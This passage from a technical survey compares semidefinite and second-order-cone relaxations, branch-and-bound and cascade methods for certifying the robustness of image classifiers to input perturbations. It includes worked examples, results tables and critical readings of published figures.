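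The other technique they tested, the penalty method in the table, changes the objective to reduce the excess in one direction, that of the objective itself. On the ten-layer network, it lowered the total excess from 31.2 to 20.4, more than the secant cuts did (to 27.1), but it certified nothing. A smaller total excess therefore doesn't guarantee a better bound.

### One constraint for each ReLU

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, get their sums from the network's weights instead of from the current solution. Their certifier, BaBSDP, starts from the layered SDP with the triangle cut (LayerSDP). For a neuron without a bias, the ReLU equation is z² − sz = 0. Its left-hand side is a difference of two squares:

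z² − sz = (r² − t²)/(4ω), with r = (1 + ω)z − s and t = s + (ω − 1)z.

Here ω = √(1 + ‖w‖²), where ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's weight vector. With this ω, the coefficients of r and t are the eigenvectors of the equation's matrix, and those of t correspond to the negative eigenvalue.

The relaxation requires the entries for r² and t² to be equal. Positive semidefiniteness makes the entry for r² at least the square of r. If the entry for t² is exactly the square of t, then the square of r is at most the square of t, and so z(z − s) ≤ 0. Since z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, the product must be zero, and z is the true ReLU output. Requiring the entry for t² to equal the square of t at every neuron therefore makes the relaxation exact, even if the matrix does not have rank one. A bias adds only a linear term and does not affect the argument.

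The equation is not convex, so the certifier replaces it with the chord over the range of t. If the resulting bound is not positive, it branches:

1. Choose the neuron with the largest gap between the entry for t² and the square of t, weighted by the size of the negative eigenvalue.
2. Cut the range of t at its midpoint and solve an SDP for each half.
3. Continue with whichever open subproblem has the lowest margin, and stop when that margin is positive.

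In the two-neuron example, t for the first neuron is s₁ + 0.73z₁, which ranges from −2a to 3.46a. The chord over this range is too loose to exclude the SDP's solution, so the bound stays at 2.41a. Splitting the range at its midpoint, 0.73a, excludes that solution from both halves. In the upper half, however, the excess of 1.87a² is only just over the limit of 1.82a², so a slightly different solution meets the limit, and the bound on that half falls by at most 0.001a.

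Lan and colleagues prove that branching never loosens the bound and say that it can, in principle, continue until the bound reaches the true margin. The allowed excess shrinks to zero as the ranges do, so enough splits should certify any input with a positive margin. But the number of splits could be enormous. Fixing a ReLU as on or off makes it linear at once, whereas each midpoint split only quarters the allowed excess. On an unsafe input, the lowest margin never becomes positive and the published algorithm does not search for adversarial examples, so only an iteration limit would stop it.

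### What the extra solves achieved

Lan and colleagues tested BaBSDP on 100 images per network, at the same perturbation sizes as for IterSDP, their iterative method. Cells with two numbers show certified accuracy in per cent and average solver time per image in seconds. The last column is the difference in average time multiplied by 100 images.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD | LayerSDP | BaBSDP | Extra images certified | Extra solver hours |
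|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 94 | 91 / 2,036 | 92 / 2,161 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Trained against a linear relaxation | 80 | 80 / 260 | 80 / 284 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Trained with a gradient penalty | 84 | 84 / 6,643 | 84 / 6,800 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 6×100 | 91 | 75 / 1,034 | 80 / 1,379 | 5 | 9.6 |
| 9×100 | 86 | 35 / 446 | 47 / 625 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 6×200 | 96 | 92 / 3,180 | 93 / 3,875 | 1 | 19.3 |
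| 3×20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 17 / 3,663 | 18 / 5,315 | 1 | 45.9 |

Certifying one more image took about 25 minutes of extra solver time on the 9×100 network, almost two hours on the 6×100 network and 46 hours on the CIFAR-10 network.

The times also suggest that the certifier did little branching. On 9×100, LayerSDP leaves 65 images uncertified. Divided among those images, the extra time is 275 seconds each. That is less than one average LayerSDP solve, and a single split requires two. Unless these images are unusually quick to solve, most of the 12-point gain must come from the new constraints before any split. Results for the constraints without branching would settle this, but Lan and colleagues do not report them.

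The product cuts of 2022 certified more images than BaBSDP on 6×100, and also on 9×100 if ε was the same, but they took no less time per certificate. In the tests with looser pre-activation bounds, each additional certified image took about 1.8 hours on 6×100 and 3 hours on 9×100. Both kinds of constraint are linear in the matrix entries, so a certifier could use them together, though the 2023 experiments did not include this combination. IterSDP did slightly better than BaBSDP on 6×100, with 83%, but took almost three times as long. For 9×100, the two papers report identical results, 47% and 625 seconds, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

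Beta-CROWN instead uses a looser bound that is fast enough to allow many more splits. On 9×100 it leads both IterSDP and BaBSDP by 22 points, though it ran on a graphics processor. On 6×200 BaBSDP certifies 93% to Beta-CROWN's 84%, but LayerSDP had already certified 92% without splitting.

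## Cheaper relaxations that keep part of the semidefinite coupling

Beta-CROWN does well with fast bounds that treat the neurons separately. A fast certifier that kept even part of the SDP's coupling might do better. One approach adds a single semidefinite term to bound propagation, and another imposes the matrix condition on only a few pairs of values. Cascades run the full SDP only where faster certifiers fail.

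### One multiplier per layer

Bound propagation gives loose bounds when the region is a Euclidean ball. The lines that bound each ReLU from above and below must hold over that neuron's whole range, so together they hold over the whole box around the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes of the lines but moves them closer to the ReLUs, which is valid because the neurons cannot all reach the ends of their ranges at once.

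Suppose the values x entering a layer lie in a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, and the margin weights the layer's outputs by cᵢ. For given slopes gᵢ, the certifier needs a constant h, the offset, such that

Σ cᵢReLU(xᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢxᵢ + h

for every x in the ball. Inside the ball, ‖x − x̂‖² − ρ² is never positive. For any λ > 0, adding λ/2 times this quantity to Σ cᵢReLU(xᵢ) − Σ gᵢxᵢ therefore cannot raise it. The result is a sum with one term per neuron, and each term is a parabola on either side of zero. Minimizing the terms one by one gives

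h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + Σ φᵢ²/λ],

φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0}.

The paper derives the same formula from the dual of an SDP in which each neuron has its own 3 × 3 matrix and only the ball's limit on the squares links the neurons. A full SDP needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons, while this formula adds only λ. The certifier improves λ by gradient steps and, as in Dathathri and colleagues' dual method, the bound is valid after any step.

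For example, let z₁ = ReLU(x₁) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂), where the inputs fill the disc of radius 1 around zero. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangles give

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

To bound the sum from above, set both cᵢ to −1 and keep the slopes gᵢ = −½. Both φᵢ are then −½, and the offset is −½(λ + 1/(2λ)). The best λ is 1/√2, which gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.71.

SDP-CROWN's constant is smaller than bound propagation's by a factor of √2. Since x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.41 on the disc, bound propagation gives a final upper bound of 1.71, while SDP-CROWN gives 1.41, the true maximum. The whole bound can improve by a factor of √2 if the slopes cancel further back in the network. In a three-layer example from the paper, the network computes −|x₁ − x₂| on a disc of radius 1. Bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2, while SDP-CROWN gives −1.41, which is exact.

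For a ball centred at zero, bound propagation's offset is −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the negative slopes. SDP-CROWN replaces that sum with the square root of the sum of their squares. The improvement is therefore at most a factor of √n, reached when all n slopes are negative and equal, and there is none when only one slope is negative. The paper proves that, for a ball centred at zero, SDP-CROWN's offset is the best possible for the given slopes. In the two-neuron example used throughout, with a ball of radius a in place of the box, SDP-CROWN gives the true maximum of 2a and bound propagation gives 2.41a.

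SDP-CROWN's formula can be loose when the ball's centre is not zero. For the neuron whose incoming value lies between −4 and 1, the ball is one-dimensional and centred at −1.5. The upper edge of the neuron's triangle is x/5 + 0.8. With the same slope, the formula gives x/5 + 1.025, which is the lowest line of that slope above the 2018 SDP's curve. The formula therefore shares that SDP's weakness on neurons with lopsided ranges. An extension in the paper adds the triangle's upper edge as a constraint, as Batten and colleagues did for the full SDP.

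### Results on networks with a small Lipschitz constant

SDP-CROWN needs a ball around the values entering every layer. The centre should be the values that the unperturbed image produces there. The printed formula for the centre leaves out the ReLUs between layers, presumably by mistake, since a ball centred without them could miss the real values. Each layer multiplies the radius by the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

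The product of these factors is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the network can magnify a change to the input. In an ordinary network, this product can make the ball too large to be useful, so the SDP-CROWN team retrained every test network to keep it small. The retrained networks' accuracy on unperturbed MNIST images was only 79% for the fully connected network and 89.5% for the large convolutional one.

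The next table gives results on the first 200 test images. Cells with two numbers show certified accuracy in per cent and seconds per image. Neuron counts include inputs and outputs. The Lipschitz bound subtracts a multiple of the radius from the unperturbed margin, using only the product of the stretch factors.

| Network | Neurons | Radius | Accuracy under PGD | SDP-CROWN | Bound propagation | Best branch-and-bound | Lipschitz bound |
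|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 1.2 | 41 / 173 | 29 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 / 12 | 0 / 17 | 19.5 / 248 | 77.5 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 / 88 | 0 / 66 | 0 / 304 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5 | 49 / 12 | 7.5 / 3.8 | 20 / 201 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 / 16 | 0 / 8.7 | 3 / 193 | 33 |
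| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 / 73 | 2.5 / 47 | 6 / 282 | 47.5 |

The new offset greatly improves bound propagation, but much of the certified accuracy comes from the training. The Lipschitz bound takes about a second at most and beats branch-and-bound on every network in the table except the first. SDP-CROWN improves on the Lipschitz bound's result by 2.5 to 4 percentage points on MNIST and 10 to 16.5 points on the CIFAR-10 networks. Using an SDP to estimate the Lipschitz constant more tightly helped little, raising the Lipschitz result on the fully connected network from 29% to 30.5%.

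According to its abstract, SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of SDP methods, but the only direct comparison is on the fully connected network. There, Chiu and Zhang's factorized SDP certified 53% of the images in about 18 minutes each, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%. The 53% may be too high, because when Chiu and colleagues attacked the same network at the same radius in their 2026 follow-up, the attack failed on only 50.5% of the images. SDP-CROWN's result is 32.5% in both papers, so the images are probably the same. If so, at least five of the factorized SDP's certificates are wrong.

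All these tests use Euclidean balls, so they do not show that SDP-CROWN helps against per-pixel perturbations. One could apply the formula to a ball enclosing the perturbation box. In the two-neuron example this gives 2.41a, the same as the 2018 SDP, while the triangles give 3a. But that example has only two inputs, so the ball's radius is √2 times the box's half-width. For an MNIST box with ε = 0.1, the radius is 2.8, almost three times the largest radius tested.

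### Keeping the shape of the region

A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. In an example from the SDP-CROWN paper, a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) turns a disc of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc containing that ellipse is 2.6 times as wide as the ellipse in its narrow direction. An ellipse with horizontal and vertical axes fits better, but it still doesn't match the tilt.

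Chiu and colleagues call this kind of looseness geometric loss, as distinct from functional loss, which comes from choosing poor lines over a given region. SDP-CROWN has functional loss because it takes its slopes from ordinary bound propagation, which chooses them for a box. The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, optimizes the slopes as well as the offset. It also keeps the constraint that the incoming values equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's region.

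With that fact included, λ becomes a list of multipliers, one per neuron, and the bound needs a number σ for which

σI − D Wᵀdiag(λ)W D ⪰ 0,

where the diagonal matrix D holds the half-axes of the previous region. Checking this condition exactly at every step would take too much computation. SDP-CROWN in effect uses a σ large enough for the worst possible direction, based on the largest stretch factor and the largest multiplier. Chiu and colleagues instead go through the rows of D Wᵀdiag(λ)W D and add the diagonal entry to a weighted sum of the absolute values of the others. If σ is at least as large as the result for every row, the matrix condition holds. The weights are adjustable, so the certifier optimizes them too. In a convolutional layer most entries of the matrix are zero, which makes the sums quick to compute on a graphics processor.

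The following table covers networks that nobody had trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. The figures are percentages of images.

| Network and training | Radius | Accuracy under PGD | Affine-image, with branch-and-bound | Affine-image | SDP-CROWN | Best earlier branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 98 | 86.5 | 69 | 42 | 30.5 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.5 | 33 | 3.5 |
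| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 32/255 | 63.5 | 49 | 39.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial | 32/255 | 53 | 42 | 37.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 |

The Lipschitz bound certifies no images on any of these networks. SDP-CROWN certifies some images but leaves large gaps, and on one network it does worse than branch-and-bound. The affine-image method closes much of the gap, although these tests impose its constraint only on the first layer. It takes 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 8 for SDP-CROWN.

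On the retrained networks, Chiu and colleagues kept the original ball, so the improvement comes from better slopes. On the fully connected MNIST network, for example, certified accuracy rose from 32.5% to 44%. Branch-and-bound raised it further to 49.5%, one point below the attack result, in about 8 seconds per image.

Chiu and colleagues compare their method with SDP-CROWN, other bound-propagation certifiers and the Lipschitz bound, but not with a full SDP or either of the two approaches below. Those two approaches have been tested only on per-pixel perturbations.

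### Conditions on pairs of values

A matrix can only be positive semidefinite if all its 2 × 2 blocks are. For two values a and b, this requires

P[ab]² ≤ P[a²]P[b²],

with neither square negative. Solvers can handle this inequality, a second-order-cone condition, much faster than a condition on the whole matrix. The drawback is that it never constrains three values together. In the 3 × 3 correlation matrix from the first section, the 2 × 2 conditions allow the third entry to be anything from −1 to 1, not just 0.62 or more.

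*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) starts from the triangle relaxation and adds matrix entries only for selected products. A product can pair a neuron with one of its inputs, two neurons in the same layer, or two values in the previous layer. Each selected product must satisfy the 2 × 2 condition and four inequalities that come from multiplying the limits on its two factors. Lan and colleagues' product cuts are three of these four inequalities.

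Here, a single residual term replaces most of the products in each neuron's ReLU equation. Interval arithmetic bounds the residual.

To choose the products, the certifier estimates how strongly each neuron affects the rival class's score, using a backward pass like CROWN's. It multiplies this influence by the width of the neuron's range and keeps the highest-scoring neurons. It also keeps the values from the previous layer with the widest ranges, then scores pairs of these candidates by influence, weight and range. The certifier repeats this selection for each image and rival class, whereas Lan and colleagues ranked their cuts by the network's weights alone.

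If all three relaxations use the same limits and linear constraints, the SDP's bound is at least as tight as the second-order-cone bound, which is at least as tight as the linear one. Adding products to the selection cannot loosen the bound. The ordering need not hold for the tested certifiers, because the 2018 SDP has no triangle constraints. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their appendix.

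The two-neuron example shows how much of the coupling can survive. With every product included, the inequalities for the first neuron give

P[x₁z₁] ≤ a·P[z₁] and P[x₂z₁] ≤ 2a² + 2a·P[x₂] − a·P[z₁].

The ReLU equation makes P[z₁²] the sum of these two products, so P[z₁²] is at most 2a² + 2a·P[x₂]. Similarly, P[z₂²] is at most 2a² − 2a·P[x₂]. Their sum is at most 4a², which limits z₁ + z₂ to √8·a, or about 2.83a. The relaxation attains this value, so it keeps less than a third of the SDP's improvement over the triangles. If the relaxation omits either input product for each neuron, the residual is wide enough to return the bound to 3a.

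### How much the selected pairs contribute

Maleki and colleagues' main comparison uses an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained with a gradient penalty, at ε = 0.1. The linear certifier proved 12.31% of the images safe, the second-order-cone certifier 52.31% and the 2018 SDP 86.15%, while 90.00% survived PGD. The second-order-cone certifier took 0.31 minutes per image and the SDP took 328.98, about a thousand times as long.

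Coupling probably explains little of the 40-point gain over the linear certifier. The network has 392,000 products of an input with a neuron, and the standard settings keep at most 16 of them, plus 16 products of other kinds. If each selected product is given its true value in any solution of the triangle relaxation, all the added inequalities hold, except perhaps some of the ReLU equations. For a neuron with no selected input product, the residual is always wide enough to satisfy the equation, so the neuron keeps its full triangle. With these settings, the new constraints can therefore affect at most 16 of the 500 neurons.

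A weak linear baseline is a more likely explanation. Maleki and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's linear method, which can compute a quick dual bound without solving the linear program to optimality, but they solved the second-order-cone problem with an accurate solver. Other teams' linear relaxations certified 35% and 39.5% on a network of the same design and training at the same ε. An earlier paper by Maleki and Adibi, which shares several authors with this one, reported 42%. A fair test would solve the triangle relaxation with the same solver and limits, then add the selected pairs.

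The same doubt applies to the other comparisons with the linear certifier. On a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 0% to 86.67%. On a similar CIFAR-10 network it rose from 2% to 41.02%, but at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with two hidden layers, the second-order-cone certifier proved 60% of the images safe at ε = 0.1. This is surprisingly high, since PGD found errors on 20% of the images at only ε = 0.03 on Salman and colleagues' network, which was also ordinarily trained and had two hidden layers. Maleki and colleagues give no attack result for their network, so we can't compare the 60% with an upper limit on the share of images that are safe.

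The comparison with α,β-CROWN does not depend on the linear baseline. It uses convolutional networks whose training favours certification, with 300 MNIST or 200 CIFAR-10 images per network. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Dataset and training | ε in training | ε tested | Accuracy under PGD | Second-order cone | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, interval bounds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.67 | 88.33 | 87.33 |
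| MNIST, Wong and Kolter's method | 0.1 | 0.1 | 72.33 | 69.67 | 70.00 |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter's method | 0.3 | 0.3 | 51.33 | 51.00 | 48.33 |
| MNIST, CROWN with interval bounds | 0.1 | 0.15 | 32.00 | 8.00 | out of memory |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN with interval bounds | 2/255 | 2/255 | 39.50 | 39.50 | 39.50 |

The second-order-cone certifier and α,β-CROWN both finished in 18 settings. The second-order-cone certifier verified more images in 14 of them and fewer in one, but the difference was never more than eight images. It took about as long as α,β-CROWN on MNIST (43 seconds per image against 40) and two and a half times as long on CIFAR-10 (305 against 120).

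α,β-CROWN ran with a limit of 120 seconds per rival class on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, so more time or memory might reverse these small differences. The second-order-cone results also depend partly on SCS, a first-order solver. Its approximate optimum is not automatically a valid bound, and Maleki and colleagues describe no final correction like the one that Dathathri and colleagues apply. When only a few images separate the certifiers, that could affect the ranking.

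### Running the SDP only where it is needed

A cascade runs fast certifiers first and passes only the unresolved cases to slower ones. Maleki and Adibi propose running a linear certifier on each image, then the 2018 SDP on the images that remain uncertified. One valid proof is enough to certify an image, so the cascade certifies every image that at least one of its members would certify, and its certified accuracy is at least that of its best member. This guarantee assumes that every stage is sound, because a wrong certificate from an early stage still counts toward the total.

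If the first certifier takes time T₁ and certifies a share p of the images, and the second takes T₂, the average time per image is

T₁ + (1 − p)T₂.

Maleki and Adibi tested two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons at ε = 0.1. On the network trained with a gradient penalty, the linear certifier proved 42% of the images safe, and the cascade reduced the average time from 328.98 to 190.8 minutes. On the other, trained against a linear relaxation, the linear certifier proved 82% safe, and the average fell to 59.22 minutes. The cascade's certified accuracy was 88% on both networks, the same as with the SDP alone.

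The two cascade times are exactly 58% and 18% of 328.98 minutes, which the paper lists as the SDP's time on both networks. They therefore seem to come from the formula rather than from timing a cascade. The formula assumes that the images left for the SDP take as long as the average image. Harder images may take longer, but the certifier can also stop at the first class it fails to exclude, which saves time on unsafe images.

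Maleki and Adibi also build a cascade inside the SDP by first solving it without some of its constraints. Without the constraint that a neuron's output must be at least its incoming value, the SDP took 152 minutes instead of 329 and still certified 88% of images. Running this version first and the full SDP on the rest took 192 minutes on average. For the combination with the linear certifier, they report 111 minutes, which is 58% of 192. But the 192-minute average includes the easy images that the linear certifier has already removed. Their stage times give about 128 minutes, based on 152 minutes for the 58% of images that remain and another 329 minutes for the 12% that need the full SDP.

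The second-order-cone paper applies the cascade to each rival class separately. If a linear bound certifies an image against seven of its nine rival classes, the class-wise cascade runs the SDP only on the other two, whereas an image-wise cascade would run it on all nine. The class-wise version also stops processing an image as soon as the SDP fails on one class. It still certifies every image that the SDP alone would, because each class passes at the last stage or earlier. It can also certify an image that no single method in the cascade could, if different methods certify it against different classes.

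The next table gives Maleki and colleagues' results on the network with the gradient penalty.

| Certifier | Certified, % | Minutes per image | Time saved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP alone | 86.15 | 328.98 | – |
| Linear, then staged SDP, by image | 86.15 | 168.33 | 48.83 |
| Second-order cone, then staged SDP, by image | 86.15 | 91.86 | 72.08 |
| Linear, second-order cone, then SDP, by class | 86.15 | 70.61 | 78.54 |
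| Linear, second-order cone, then staged SDP, by class | 86.15 | 45.06 | 86.30 |

The times for the two per-image cascades again match the formula, using the earlier paper's 192 minutes for the staged SDP. The times for the class-wise cascades do not follow from the formula, so they may be real measurements. One SDP takes about 37 minutes per class, so 70.61 minutes is roughly two SDP solves per image instead of nine.

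These savings are relative to a slow SDP and weak first stages. On a network of this kind, Batten and colleagues had already cut the 2018 SDP's time by 81% without a cascade. If Beta-CROWN is the first stage and performs as it did on such a network in Lan and colleagues' 2023 tests, the formula gives about 80 minutes per image, even for a cascade that works by image and uses the 2018 SDP. Maleki and Adibi left out the leading certifiers, arguing that including them would mainly confirm the theorem about accuracy. The theorem does not predict how much time a cascade with those certifiers would save, and neither paper measures it.

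## Certifying all classes in one problem and removing stable neurons

A class-wise cascade solves a separate SDP for each rival class that faster certifiers could not exclude. With 100 classes, that can mean 99 SDPs for one image. In 2026 Boyer and colleagues replaced these with a single SDP that covers every rival, and made it smaller by removing the neurons that are always on. Both changes save computation, but each can loosen the bound. They use some of the saved time to add more product cuts, which tighten the bound again.

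### One selector for each rival

Let f₀ be the correct class's score and fⱼ the score of rival j. The all-class problem gives each rival a selector βⱼ, which is either 0 or 1, and requires the selectors to add up to 1. It then minimizes

f₀ − Σ βⱼfⱼ

over the inputs and the selectors together. For any given input, the minimum selects the rival with the highest score, which gives the smallest margin for that input. The minimum over all inputs is therefore the smallest of the per-class minima, and if it is positive, the input is safe against every rival.

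Exact certifiers already used switches like these. Tjeng and colleagues give each class a 0-or-1 switch that shows whether it has the highest score. Before solving, they drop every class whose score has an upper limit no higher than the lower limit on some other class's score.

In an SDP, the 0-or-1 condition becomes βⱼ² = βⱼ. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so βⱼfⱼ involves the products of βⱼ and those outputs. The layered SDP can store these products in its last matrix, with one extra row per selector. For the 9×100 network, this matrix grows from 201 rows to 210, and the certifier solves one SDP instead of up to nine.

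### Why merging the classes can loosen the bound

Merging the classes doesn't change the exact problem's answer, but it can loosen the relaxation's bound, because the relaxation lets selectors take fractional values. Suppose two rivals have scores x₁ and x₂, each between −a and a. Solving a separate relaxation for each rival gives the correct maximum, a. In the merged relaxation, both selectors can be ½. In the vector picture, βⱼ² = βⱼ means that the squared length of a selector's vector equals its value, so these two vectors have length 1/√2, and they are perpendicular. If the vector for x₁ has length a and points along the first selector's vector, the matrix entry for β₁x₁ is a/√2, or 0.71a. The same is possible for the second rival, so the bound on the rivals' score rises to 1.41a.

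If a number is at most a, half of it is at most 0.5a, so the entry of 0.71a is impossible for real values. The product cut β₁(a − x₁) ≥ 0 rules out this entry. Adding the matching cut for the second rival returns the bound to a.

Linear relaxations have the same difficulty. If Tjeng and colleagues' two switches are both ½, their inequalities allow the highest score to be as large as 2a in this example, unless the program also limits that score directly. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives a general way to write such a maximum so that relaxing the switches loses as little tightness as possible.

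Hidden neurons also loosen the relaxation, and cuts on the selectors do not fix this. Multiplying a ReLU equation by a selector gives products of three values, but the matrix has entries only for products of two. The relaxation can therefore satisfy the ReLU equation on average over the rival classes without satisfying it for each one.

The two-neuron example shows how merging can loosen the bound. Let the first rival still score z₁ + z₂, and add a second rival that always scores 2.41a, exactly the SDP's bound for the first. Solved separately, both problems give 2.41a. The merged relaxation can reach 2.71a by setting both selectors to ½. In the first rival's half, x₁ is a, x₂ is 0 and each neuron outputs 1.5a, the most that the triangle allows. In the second rival's half, the inputs and outputs are all 0. The relaxation limits the excess in the squares only on average over the two halves,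 and the second rival's score does not depend on the neurons, so the first rival's half can use the excess from both. This solution satisfies the product of each selector with every linear constraint, but product cuts between inputs and neurons exclude it. A merged SDP may therefore need many more cuts than a separate one.

### Cuts for pairs of rivals

Boyer and colleagues add two cuts for each pair of rivals i and j. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits on a rival's score. The first cut rearranges to

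(1 − βᵢ − βⱼ)(fᵢ − Lᵢ) + βⱼ(Uⱼ − fⱼ) ≥ 0.

Both terms are products of non-negative quantities, so this is another product cut. The second is

βⱼfⱼ ≥ fᵢ − (1 − βⱼ)Uᵢ.

If the problem selects rival j, this cut requires j to score at least as high as i. Otherwise it only repeats the upper limit on fᵢ. The second cut excludes real combinations in which the selected rival is not the highest-scoring one. The bound is still valid because every input keeps the selection that gives its smallest margin.

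Without this ordering cut, the merged relaxation could not be tighter than separate relaxations with the same constraints, because setting the selector to 1 for the rival with the lowest margin and to 0 for the others turns that rival's separate solution into a feasible solution of the merged problem. A per-class certifier could also use the ordering cut by searching for attacks by rival j only where j scores highest among the rivals.

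### Substituting out the always-on neurons

Batten and colleagues delete always-off neurons from the SDP, which leaves its optimum unchanged, but keep the always-on ones. An always-on neuron returns a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus its bias, so a program can substitute that sum wherever the neuron appears. If the sum contains other always-on neurons, the program can repeat the substitution through earlier layers.

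The substitution is exact for the network itself. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses stable neurons to compress networks without changing their outputs on a given set of inputs. The method could remove up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights.

The loss in the SDP comes from splitting the matrix by layers. Suppose an always-on neuron feeds a neuron with output z in the next layer. The ReLU equation for z contains the product of z and the always-on neuron's output, which has an entry in the matrix for those two layers. After the substitution, the equation instead contains products of z with values from two or more layers back. No matrix in the chain covers layers that far apart, so these products have no entries.

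Boyer and colleagues replace each missing product with limits that use only the two single values. If x is the earlier value, between l and u, and z lies between 0 and U, then

xz ≥ lz, xz ≥ uz + Ux − uU,

xz ≤ uz, xz ≤ lz + Ux − lU.

(The paper swaps the lower and upper limits, presumably by mistake, since actual values would violate the inequalities as printed.) At the middle of both ranges, the product can vary by U(u − l)/2, and a neuron may need many such products.

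Each missing product has two upper limits, so the limits for m products can be combined in 2ᵐ ways. Boyer and colleagues use only two of these combinations, one with the first kind of limit for every product and one with the second. Together with the two matching lower limits, these give four inequalities per neuron, which replace the ReLU equation.

These inequalities can lose all of the SDP's coupling. In the two-neuron example, adding a layer of always-on neurons, x₁ + a and x₂ + a, between the inputs and the two neurons leaves the network's output unchanged if the biases are adjusted to compensate. If the layered SDP keeps the always-on neurons, its bound is still 2.41a. If it substitutes them out and uses the four inequalities, each neuron can output 1.5a at x₁ = a and x₂ = 0, and the bound is 3a, the same as for the triangles. Using every combination of limits would lower it to 2.83a.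 A program could merge a layer that contains only always-on neurons, but the same loss occurs if the layer also has unstable neurons that the program has to keep.

In return, each matrix needs rows only for the number 1 and the unstable neurons of its two layers (plus the pixels, in the first matrix). The exception is the last hidden layer, where Boyer and colleagues also keep the always-on neurons because the objective contains those neurons' products with the selectors.

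### Results on three networks

Boyer and colleagues compared the all-class SDP with three per-class certifiers: LayerSDP, Lan and colleagues' version of LayerSDP with product cuts, and the 2018 SDP. All of them used the MOSEK solver. α,β-CROWN supplied the pre-activation bounds, but the comparison did not include it as a certifier.

The all-class SDP used all of the product cuts on 9×100 and the CIFAR-100 network, and 60% on 9×200. The per-class version used 10%. CIFAR-100 is a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Each cell gives the number of correctly classified images that were certified and the average time per image, in seconds, for all classes together.

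| Network | ε | All-class SDP | Per-class, with 10% of the product cuts | LayerSDP | 2018 SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100, MNIST | 0.026 | 25 of 96 / 5,896 | 41 of 96 / 3,699 | 41 of 96 / 559 | – / 6,717 (30 images) |
| 9×200, MNIST | 0.015 | 71 of 100 / 5,054 | 56 of 100 / 12,184 | 56 of 100 / 906 | – / 48,817 (30 images) |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 121 of 139 / 2,091 | – / 92,776 (one image) | – / 72,136 (one image) | solver failed |

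These counts are not comparable with those in earlier papers, because Boyer and colleagues retrained all three networks on PGD examples and, for MNIST, used the first ten training images of each class. LayerSDP's 35% on 9×100 in 2021 and its 43% here were therefore measured with different weights and different images.

On 9×100, LayerSDP certified 41 images. The all-class SDP certified 16 fewer and took more than ten times as long. It had all of the product cuts and LayerSDP had none, so a per-class SDP with the same cuts would have certified at least 41 images. Unless the solver failed on some images, merging the classes and substituting out neurons together reduced the number of certified images by at least 16.

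On 9×200, the all-class SDP certified 15 more images than either per-class method. Merging the classes cannot raise the count by itself, so the gain most likely comes from the larger share of product cuts or from the ordering cut. Boyer and colleagues credit the product cuts. However, they did not run a per-class SDP with either 60% of the product cuts or the ordering cut, so the table does not show which explanation is right.

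LayerSDP is also fast enough to run before the all-class SDP on this network. If the all-class SDP then took its average time on each of the 44 images that LayerSDP left uncertified, the two together would take about 3,100 seconds per image instead of 5,054 and would certify at least 71 images. A class-wise cascade could also use selectors only for the rival classes that LayerSDP had not excluded.

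Boyer and colleagues describe their method as the best on two of the three networks, but one of these is the CIFAR-100 network, for which no other method has a certified count. That network classifies only 139 of its 1,000 images correctly, and the method certifies 121 of them, a certified accuracy of 12.1%, at a tiny perturbation of 0.001. Without an attack result or a count from a fast certifier, the 121 certificates are little evidence of how tight the relaxation is.

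### The product cuts that changed nothing

In Boyer and colleagues' table, LayerSDP, the per-class method, certified no more images on either MNIST network when 10% of the product cuts were added, and it took 7 to 13 times as long. Their text nevertheless says that the cuts improve the method's certification rate. Cuts cannot loosen a relaxation, so the bounds may have improved on some images, but apparently not enough to make any of the 99 remaining margins positive.

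This result is surprising because the cuts doubled certified accuracy on the original 9×100 network in Lan and colleagues' tests. Much of that gain may have come from their second round, which used 20% of the cuts. The retrained weights may also contribute to the difference.

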